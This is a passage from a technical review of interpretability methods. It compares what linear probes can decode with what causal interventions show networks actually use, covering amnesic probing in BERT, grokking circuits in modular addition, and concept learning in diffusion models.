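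In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the activation at an earlier layer towards the city's true coordinates and less accurate when they moved it away, while random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activation to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Because the classifier is itself a probe, this result shows a link between two readings of the activations and gives little evidence about what GPT-Neo would write.

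The second experiment tested which country the model named after "is located in the country of". Editing the city's activation towards its true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while editing it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. But pushing an activation further and further from the true location may simply damage it, and they report no random control for this experiment. It would be more convincing if GPT-Neo wrote "Argentina" after they edited Tokyo's activation towards Argentina's location.

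Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on single neurons in Llama-2. One neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model's prediction for the decade changed for all three works they tried. They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer. They also set a "space neuron" to zero and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. The correct next word was "Europe" in five of them, so that neuron may indicate a region rather than a coordinate.

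Even a successful intervention would not show whether a network stores a map or only word associations. If it stores only an association with words about Argentina, changing that feature should still make it write "Argentina". Testing for a map requires a question that can't be answered from the country alone. For example, a researcher could shift Lyon's activation north along the probe's latitude direction and check whether the model now places Lyon north of Dijon but still in France.

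### Dating the remainder

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested searching checkpoints for the moment when features such as "is in France" join into a coherent geometry, but did not do so. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) probed models of different sizes on the same set of world places. Probe accuracy rose steadily with model size and was somewhat higher for countries whose names were more common in the training text. The study compared only finished models and did not use static word vectors as a baseline. No published study seems to have used such a baseline to date when a model acquires a representation of places or years.

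The baseline could change the date considerably. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learn which pairs of words tend to occur together before they learn more complex patterns. The early part of a probe's curve may therefore show when the model learned these associations. In the following example, the last row uses Barenholtz's results for latitude in Pythia, and the other rows are invented. The second column gives a probe's score on the average of the checkpoint's input vectors for the name, before any layer has processed them.

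| Training step | R², input vectors | R², later layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 143,000 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

If onset is defined as the checkpoint where a score passes its halfway mark, the later layer's onset is at step 1,000, the same as for the input vectors. The difference between the two scores doesn't pass its halfway mark until step 16,000.

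Subtracting one R² from another assumes that the later layer still contains everything the static vectors do. This seems true of the finished networks, since adding static vectors to their activations raised R² by at most 0.01. It may not hold early in training. A safer measure is the gain from adding the activations A to the static vectors S:

R²(A and S together) − R²(S alone)

The researcher also has to choose which static vectors to subtract. Subtracting the checkpoint's own input vectors, which change during training, shows what its layers add at each step. A fixed set such as GloVe stays the same across checkpoints, which makes it easier to compare models. Article vectors are a much stronger baseline. In Barenholtz's comparison, they score 0.79 on latitude and the finished Pythia model scores 0.77, so the map would have no onset under that baseline.

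Any accuracy beyond what word statistics explain could still come from better sorting by country. To find out when a model acquires a map, one would have to repeat the tests within countries and on held-out regions at each checkpoint, and find the first checkpoint at which shifting the model's representation of Lyon north changes its answer about Dijon.

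## Linguistic features that are present but not used

A network can encode a feature that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a feature could not help with the task, and found that probes could still decode it.

### Training without a use for tense

The task was natural language inference, in which the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs, the researchers kept 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since every pair has the same tense, tense can't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained an identical network on an equally large sample of the whole collection. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects.

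They then froze each network, fed it some sentences with each value of the feature, and trained a probe with one hidden layer. The words that reveal the feature differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising them would not help. The table gives the probe's accuracy (%) for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | GloVe word vectors, feature varies | GloVe word vectors, feature constant | Random word vectors, feature varies | Random word vectors, feature constant |
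|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The feature could be decoded with almost the same accuracy whether or not it varied in training. Much of that accuracy came from the GloVe vectors, which were in place before the network was trained on any inference pairs. With random initial word vectors, accuracy was lower but still above chance. An untrained LSTM might do as well, as Zhang and Bowman's results for parts of speech suggest.

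In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c, compared with 50.2% for guessing.

These results show that a probe can succeed whether or not the feature helps with the training task, but they don't show that the networks didn't use the feature. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer when given one in the present tense. We also don't know how much the ordinary inference task depends on tense, so perhaps tense wasn't very useful to either network.

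### Removing a feature step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a feature from the activations and measuring how much worse the network then does its own task. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides and has activations of 768 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from BERT's last-layer activations. Its weights form a matrix W with one row, or direction, for each label.
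2. Project those directions out of every activation h.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and project out its directions too. Repeat until a linear classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Start again with the original activations, remove the same number of random directions, and compare the damage.

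If the rows of W are independent, the projection in step 2 is

h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W)h

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by W gives Wh′ = 0, so the classifier now gives every word the same scores. The repeated version of this projection is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

With two labels, removing a single direction w is enough, as in ablating the direction for plural subjects. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second positive for formal words and negative for informal ones. If the classifier finds w = (1, 0), removing that direction moves both a formal noun at (3, 1) and a formal verb at (−3, 1) to (0, 1). No classifier can now distinguish the noun from the verb, but the information about formality is intact.

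The table gives BERT's results when it can see the word it has to predict. Its accuracy before any removal is about 94%. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
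| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although a probe can predict phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing.

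Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, which is how BERT mostly trains. BERT then predicts 57 to 58% of words correctly. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy most on function words. It fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Phrase boundaries helped slightly in predicting a hidden word, although they were irrelevant to copying a visible one. Removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

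### Does a better probe score mean a more important feature?

Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation close to zero (p = 0.87) between a feature's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. But they had only six features, and with so few, a rank correlation must be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant.

The result also depends on using raw accuracy. Type of name has the highest probe accuracy in the table, but guessing the most common label already scores 86%. Subtracting that baseline from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the damage to 0.77. The higher correlation doesn't establish a link either, because the damage also grows with the number of directions removed. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a feature can be easy to decode and have no effect on a prediction.

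### Removing more than the feature

A drop in performance is hard to interpret because the classifier may find the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the right direction would classify every example correctly.

In the example with nouns and formal words, suppose the hardest noun and verb to separate are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A boundary that uses only the first number is 1 away from each, while a diagonal boundary that also uses formality is √2 (about 1.41) away. A classifier trained to maximize the margin therefore learns the diagonal boundary, with w = (1, 1), even though the first number alone separates nouns from verbs perfectly.

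Projecting out this w moves the formal noun from (3, 1) to (1, −1) and the formal verb from (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). A model that classifies formality using only the second number would label both words formal before the projection, but would label the noun informal afterward. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the difference between nouns and verbs. A second round of projection would remove the only remaining direction, and all the information with it.

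To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which one feature was constant, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, but this classifier could not learn from them because negation was constant in its training data. Kumar and colleagues then used INLP to remove negation from its representations. This should have had no effect, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal.

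Removing random directions does not catch this error, because random directions mostly miss the features the model uses. To catch it, Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT's output layer the true labels of the removed feature and retrained it. If the projection had removed only that feature, accuracy should have returned to normal. Accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the projection for dependency labels had also destroyed something else.

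That is hardly surprising after removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection takes, for each label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others, then projects out these differences in a single step. *LEACE* (2023) stops every linear classifier from detecting the feature while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy (%) after removing the feature, then its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

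| Method | Dependency labels | 45 part-of-speech tags | 12 part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7 / 12 | 12 / 56 | 62 / 90 |
| INLP, repeated | 9 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 73 / 90 |
| Mean projection | 79 / 94 | 65 / 94 | 87 / 94 |
| LEACE | 87 / 94 | 71 / 94 | 90 / 94 |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated INLP, for two of the three features, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions INLP found. By the rule of amnesic probing, this would mean there is no evidence that BERT uses those two features. For the 45 tags, INLP needed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original study.

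But the comparison was unfair because the random control removed much more from the activations than INLP did. INLP's directions partly overlap. In the version with hidden words, for example, removing 900 of them for the 45 tags lowered the number of independent dimensions in the activations by only 440. Random directions hardly overlap until they fill the space, so removing 900 of them leaves nothing.

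Mean projection and LEACE give clearer results. Removing a feature with either method does more damage than the random control in all three cases, but the loss for dependency labels is 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 for INLP. The random control is probably too mild, because removing a few dozen random directions barely changes an activation, while the differences between label averages are large by design. A stricter control would remove directions that change the activations by the same amount but encode a different feature.

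### Copies that survive removal

If removing a feature has no effect, the network may still have used a copy that the method missed. LEACE makes the average activation the same for every label, which is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the label. Suppose one number in the activation is −1 or +1 for singular nouns and −3 or +3 for plural ones, each equally often. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but a network that squares the number can always tell singular from plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests its erased activations with nonlinear classifiers. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that a variant of the method that uses the true labels can increase the information available to nonlinear models.

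Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe can fail to detect information that is present. They retrained their network on the letter task with an adversary, a classifier trained to detect the letter c, while the network was trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary ended up no better than chance, but a new probe then detected the letter with at least 94% accuracy, higher than before the adversarial training.

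BERT's later layers can also recover a removed feature. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so those layers must have rebuilt the tags from information that the projection left behind. Removing the tags at one early layer could therefore leave BERT's predictions intact even if they depend on part of speech.

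Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such methods work. They trained separate validation probes on BERT's activations and recorded how each intervention changed the probes' answers. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target feature, and selective if it leaves other features alone. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.) For the removal of a feature with two values, completeness is

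C = 1 − 2|p − ½|

averaged over examples, where p is the probability that the validation probe gives to "singular" after the removal. Perfect removal leaves the probe undecided, with p = ½ and C = 1.

The test sentences were like "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target feature was the grammatical number of "boy", and the other feature was the grammatical number of "keys". In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. This completeness means that the validation probe still assigned about 83% probability to one answer on average. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite side of the boundary, from singular to plural. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72.

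Canby and colleagues point out that INLP's low score may be partly an artefact. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probe was never trained on activations like those that removal produces. This is also a reason to prefer swapping a feature's value to erasing it. BERT's verb form was correct in 98.6% of cases before the intervention and wrong almost every time after AlterRep. This is stronger evidence of use than a general loss of accuracy, because the output changed in the way expected from swapping the feature.

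No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, while methods that follow a nonlinear probe's gradient were best in the first nine. Finding no effect with one method at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

### Readable in one place, influential in another

More recent studies compare probes and interventions throughout a network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. An extra position, called the summary token, gathers information from the patches and produces the final answer. They trained the network until it could count up to ten black shapes perfectly, then copied activations between images.

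Huang and Chang tested a network that counts shapes, using one image with shapes A and B and another with only A. When they copied A's middle-layer activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the network changed its answer from one to two. Yet linear probes read the count poorly from these activations. In the last layers, probes on the same image patches were more than 90% accurate, but copying their activations did not change the answer. Probes on the summary token were already about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying its activations changed the answer only in the last layers.

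The architecture explains some of this. Only the summary token produces the answer, so the patches cannot affect it after the last layer, however clearly they encode the count. When a summary token is copied in the middle of the network, it still receives information from the patches in later layers. That information can overwrite the copy, much as the Othello network partly restored a disc that researchers had changed.

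The middle-layer patches are more surprising, but their effect was imprecise. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, copying the remaining shape's activation raised the answer to two, never to three. This pattern held across 20 pairs of images. These patches seem to encode the count only roughly, which would also explain the poor probe scores.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied a feature that a language model has to infer, its conversation partner's level of expertise. They had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research. The characters ranged from school student to professor but never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's expertise was most accurate at layer 8, at 79%, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for a classifier using surface features of the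 text. By layer 40, the probe's accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, and added the difference between their activations to one of the two runs. The effect was

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

where p is a probe's confidence, at the last layer, in the expertise level of the conversation that supplied the change. An effect of 0 means that the change had vanished by then, and 1 means that it arrived in full. The effect was 0.01 for a change at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

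This shows that the signal at layer 8 doesn't survive to the end by itself, but it is weaker evidence about when the model uses expertise. The difference between two conversations includes everything else that differs between them, such as the words the model is about to write. A late change also has fewer layers in which to fade, whatever it contains. And the main measure is another probe. Okamoto and Sarti found that late changes replaced about a third of the five most likely next words, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none, but that doesn't show the new words suited a partner with a different level of expertise.

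Features within one layer can differ in the same way. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a linear probe for truth in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activations into 16,384 latents and ranked these twice, once by how closely their directions matched the probe's and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

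Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13% of cases with 16 latents and in 27% with 54. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the answer in about 6% of cases, and removing random latents changed it in 1%. However, removing the latents that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did.

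Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents partly for their effect on the output, which gave those latents an advantage. The probe's list also doesn't account for how active each latent is, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. When the researchers selected latents by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned latents. So part of the gap comes from a poor method of identifying what the probe reads, rather than from information the model doesn't use.

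Differences in decodability between models also don't reliably predict differences in causal use. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next type of event in a story the model was writing. Of four models, Gemma 4 had the highest probe scores. But in a trial with 30 stories per condition, steering with the probe for relationship-changing events had no consistent effect on Gemma's stories, whereas the same method worked in both directions on OLMo 3.1. Steering Gemma may have required a different layer or strength.

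### Layers are not checkpoints

All these experiments used finished models. When Okamoto and Sarti write that expertise is "encoded early", they mean in layer 8 of 80, not at an early stage of training. In a forward pass, information always reaches layer 8 before layer 36, but during training the model may have learned to respond to expertise in its later layers first, or in both at the same time. The results show that a feature can be decodable without being influential, but not whether it became decodable or influential first. Finding out requires repeating both measurements during training, as researchers have done with Pythia models of several sizes.

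Amnesic probing would need changes to track when a network starts using a feature during training. INLP removes directions until the probe fails, so it might remove 700 at one checkpoint and 200 at another, and the damage would differ even if the network's use of the feature had not changed. Mean projection would avoid this problem because it removes the same number of directions every time. Accuracy is also a poor measure early in training, when the network predicts few words correctly and its accuracy cannot fall much. The odds between two verb forms would be a better measure.

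## Modular addition: dating a known circuit by removing it

Amnesic probing uses a classifier to find the directions that carry a feature, and the classifier can pick the wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this problem if they already know how a network computes its answers. They know this for addition modulo 113, so they can remove an identified part of the computation at every checkpoint and measure the effect.

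### Grokking

In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, which gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with numbers from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each epoch, or pass through the training pairs, was a single training step. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps reduce the loss.

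By about epoch 1,400, the network had memorised the training pairs, but it still failed on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump grokking and first reported it in 2022.

### Addition with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations. The network represents each number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, for a few values of k called key frequencies. In their main run, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency works like a dial whose hand moves k/113 of a full turn for every unit, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. If α = w_k a and β = w_k b are the angles for the two numbers, the middle of the network combines them with the identities

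cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The readout then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 50 + 70 again. At frequency 14, the hand for 50 stands at 0.195 of a turn and the hand for 70 at 0.673, which add up to 0.867 (after rounding). The hand for 7 also stands at 0.867. With equal weights, three of the possible answers get these scores:

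| Key frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone can barely tell 7 from 15, but the five together clearly favour 7.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry these waves to the readout, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. Networks from four more training runs learned the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

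### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these removals into measures that they could apply throughout training. At a given checkpoint, they compute the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs and use a Fourier transform to write them as a sum of waves in a and b. This splits the score for each answer c into two parts:

score_c(a, b) = K_c(a, b) + R_c(a, b)

K contains the waves at the key frequencies, and R contains everything else. Restricted loss is the network's loss computed from only K and a constant. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs computed from R alone.

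A network that has memorised its training pairs works like a lookup table, and its scores should be spread thinly over thousands of waves. Removing a few of these waves therefore leaves excluded loss close to the ordinary training loss. If the network instead uses the circuit to answer the training pairs, excluded loss is high.

However, excluded loss can miss a circuit that exists but isn't yet needed. As long as memorisation is enough to fit the training pairs, removing the circuit doesn't raise the loss on them. Restricted loss can reveal such a circuit because it measures how well the network performs with only the key frequencies.

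### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Excluded loss rises for about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops. During that time, training loss hardly changes, but the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it used to get by memorisation.

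The circuit doesn't yet solve the unseen pairs because the memorising weights interfere. Suppose that, for one unseen pair, the circuit favours the right answer by 3 points while the memorising weights favour a wrong one by 5. The network gets the pair wrong. If the circuit's contribution later grows to 4 and the interference shrinks to 3, it gets the pair right. Keeping only the key frequencies removes most of the interference, so the restricted network generalises before the intact one does. (Researchers have likewise reached abilities in image generators by intervention before ordinary prompts could.)

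Restricted loss is flawed because keeping only waves in a + b partly averages the scores over all pairs with the same sum, so the network's memorised answers to training pairs can improve its predictions for unseen pairs. This effect was probably small here, because restricted loss stayed high while the network was memorising.

A network trained without weight decay also memorised its training pairs, but it never generalised and its excluded loss didn't rise. In the four additional runs with weight decay, memorisation again took about 1,400 epochs, but the later phases began and ended at different times. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately.

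### Why this is stronger evidence than a probe

The two input numbers determine their sum, so a flexible enough probe could learn to add them from the activations of an untrained network. Excluded loss doesn't require a trained classifier. It measures the network's error on modular addition after removing waves whose role in the computation Nanda and colleagues checked step by step. By measuring it throughout training, they showed that the network was using the circuit thousands of epochs before it could add unseen pairs.

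The representation came before competence only for unseen pairs. The network could already answer the training pairs by epoch 1,400, before it depended on the circuit.

Nanda and colleagues also remove the waves from the final scores, so their measures don't show which parts of the network produce them. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, examined this in two-layer transformers trained to add modulo 47. Yang compared two checkpoints in each of 12 runs: the last at which the network had memorised its training pairs but solved at most 35% of unseen pairs, and the first at which it solved at least 90% of unseen pairs and continued to generalise. To measure how much each component contributed, Yang replaced the activations of every combination of components with their averages. The word vectors, the attention layers and the layers between them all contributed more to unseen pairs at the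 later checkpoint. When the network first memorised its training pairs, the attention layers already contributed more than the layers between them, which contradicts an earlier proposal that the layers between them memorise first and attention takes over later.

### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the finished network and then measured them at earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual way to build such measures. But if a network first used frequencies 3 and 20 and later switched to 14 and 35, measures based on 14 and 35 would miss the first circuit. This method therefore dates the circuit that remains at the end of training, which may not be the first one that worked.

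One remedy is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value at each checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves.

In Yang's experiment, the damage from removing five frequencies grew between the two checkpoints by 2.79 bits per unseen pair and 1.09 bits per training pair, a difference of 1.70. These figures are relative to control networks that started from the same weights but had too few training pairs to generalise. When Yang chose the frequencies at the earlier checkpoint instead, the difference was 1.72, so choosing them with hindsight had little effect.

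Frequencies taken from the control networks still gave a difference of 1.08. Addition modulo 47 has only 23 frequencies, so two random sets of five share about one on average, and the shared starting weights may increase the overlap. Even so, much of the effect doesn't require the exact frequencies the network ends up using, so studies like this should also report the damage from removing random sets of frequencies.

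The starting weights can decide which frequencies win. For networks with one hidden layer, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the frequencies in each neuron compete during a simplified version of training from small random weights. A frequency has the best chance if it starts out large and its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already well aligned. A researcher who picks out the winners after training is therefore picking frequencies that had a head start at step 0. The researcher needs to compare their early strength with that of the losing frequencies, or this head start will look like early learning.

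He and colleagues also place the beginning of the circuit earlier. In a network that adds modulo 23, all the frequencies in a neuron grew during memorisation, at different speeds. This produced a distorted version of the final solution that fitted the training pairs but failed on new ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest kept growing, and test loss fell sharply. This is compatible with the flat restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues found, because frequencies can grow in the weights before they are strong enough to give good answers by themselves. The two networks also differed in design and in the share of pairs used for training. Even so, the relevant weights may have begun to form before epoch 1,400, where Nanda and colleagues place the start of circuit formation.

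### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Grokking is partly defined by thresholds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, because a pair counts as correct only when its margin, the score of the right answer minus the highest other score, is above zero. In the invented example, the margin rises from −2 to 1, but accuracy doesn't change until the margin passes zero. If many pairs cross zero at about the same time, a gradual improvement in their margins looks like a jump in accuracy.

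Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured such an improvement in one-hidden-layer networks that add modulo 31. In all 20 runs, over a stretch of training they chose in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new linear readout to the activations at each checkpoint, using only the training pairs. This readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

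The new readout is a linear probe that uses the same labels as the network, so extra labels can't explain why it generalises earlier. The activations supported generalisation before the network's own readout used them. This lead may be shorter or longer under ordinary training, because the networks were trained with an unusual method that, apart from weight decay, moves the weights a fixed distance at each step.

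In Yang's data, on a scale from 0 at the earlier checkpoint to 1 at the later one, a linear probe for the sum had made half its gain by 0.57 on average. The first attention layer's contribution to unseen pairs had made half its gain by 0.61. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ranges from a probe lead of 0.20 to a lag of 0.11, so these runs don't show whether decodability or use came first.

### Does the circuit bring about the jump?

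Excluded loss shows that the circuit affects the network's answers at a given checkpoint, but not whether the network would generalise sooner if the circuit formed earlier. Researchers have to change the training to test that.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports runs in which one-layer networks for addition modulo 113 had Fourier structure from the start. Without weight decay, none of ten runs generalised within 50,000 epochs, and the best test accuracy was 0.9%, which is chance. With weight decay, eight of ten generalised, after 28,550 epochs on average. With weight decay but no initial Fourier structure, two of ten generalised. The structure therefore seems to help, but a network can have it and still not use it to generalise.

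*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) adds a training term that pulls together the activations of chosen groups of input pairs. As a control, it groups pairs by a − b, which requires the same waves as a + b in a different combination. The study finds that the grokking delay depends on which structure the term favours. This is better evidence that the representation affects the timing than a correlation between two curves.

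Researchers still disagree about the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues think it drives the cleanup because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Barez and colleagues describe a related theory of competing circuits, which correctly predicted that networks can "ungrok", or lose the ability to generalise, when they continue training on too few examples.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay only spaces the numbers' vectors more evenly, and that the choice of training pairs limits how accurate the network can become. In their view, Fourier measures work by indirectly detecting this even spacing. They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the vectors of neighbouring numbers, and report that it tracks test loss almost exactly. But this distance also shrinks whenever all the vectors shrink,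 which weight decay encourages. And a measure that moves with test loss can't show that anything changed before test loss did.

### Tasks without a known algorithm

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They also can't predict when a network will generalise. For most tasks, such as choosing the right verb in a sentence, researchers have no complete algorithm from which to derive a restricted or excluded loss.

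*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't require a known circuit. The measure is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain linearly separable in at least half of random projections of the network's activations. In modular addition and two other tasks, roughly 5 to 50% of the total fall in this number for test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. This supports the view that the change is gradual, and the measure can be applied to any classification task. But it shows only how easily the classes can be separated, not whether the network uses that separation.

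## Image generation: abilities that interventions reach before prompts do

Nanda and colleagues removed interference from a network trained on modular addition by keeping only its key frequencies, which let it solve unseen pairs before the intact network could. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in image generators by strengthening a signal instead. At some checkpoints, the generators drew an unseen combination of features only when the researchers strengthened that signal.

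### Paths through concept space

Park and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Each image was 32 pixels wide and showed one circle, large or small and red or blue. The prompts consisted only of numbers for the size and the amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and kept small blue circles for the test.

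A concept space has one axis for each feature, or concept, that varies in the data. One axis here runs from red (0) to blue (1) and the other from large (0) to small (1), so a small blue circle belongs at (1, 1). To plot a training path, the researchers prompt each checkpoint for small blue circles, and a classifier scores the images for colour and size. The average scores, over 32 images from each of five runs, give one point per checkpoint. The path shows which concept the model gets wrong, while an accuracy curve shows only how often it gets the whole combination right.

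The path depends on each concept's signal, which measures how much the image changes when the concept's value changes:

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

where z is the list of concept values and G is the process that turns them into an image. Making the two colours more different strengthens the colour signal. Models learned a concept in fewer steps when its signal was stronger.

If size has the stronger signal, the path for small blue circles first heads towards (0, 1), because the model draws small red circles like those in its training data. Then the path turns sharply towards (1, 1). Park and colleagues suspected that the model acquires the ability to combine the two concepts at this turn, although its images are still wrong.

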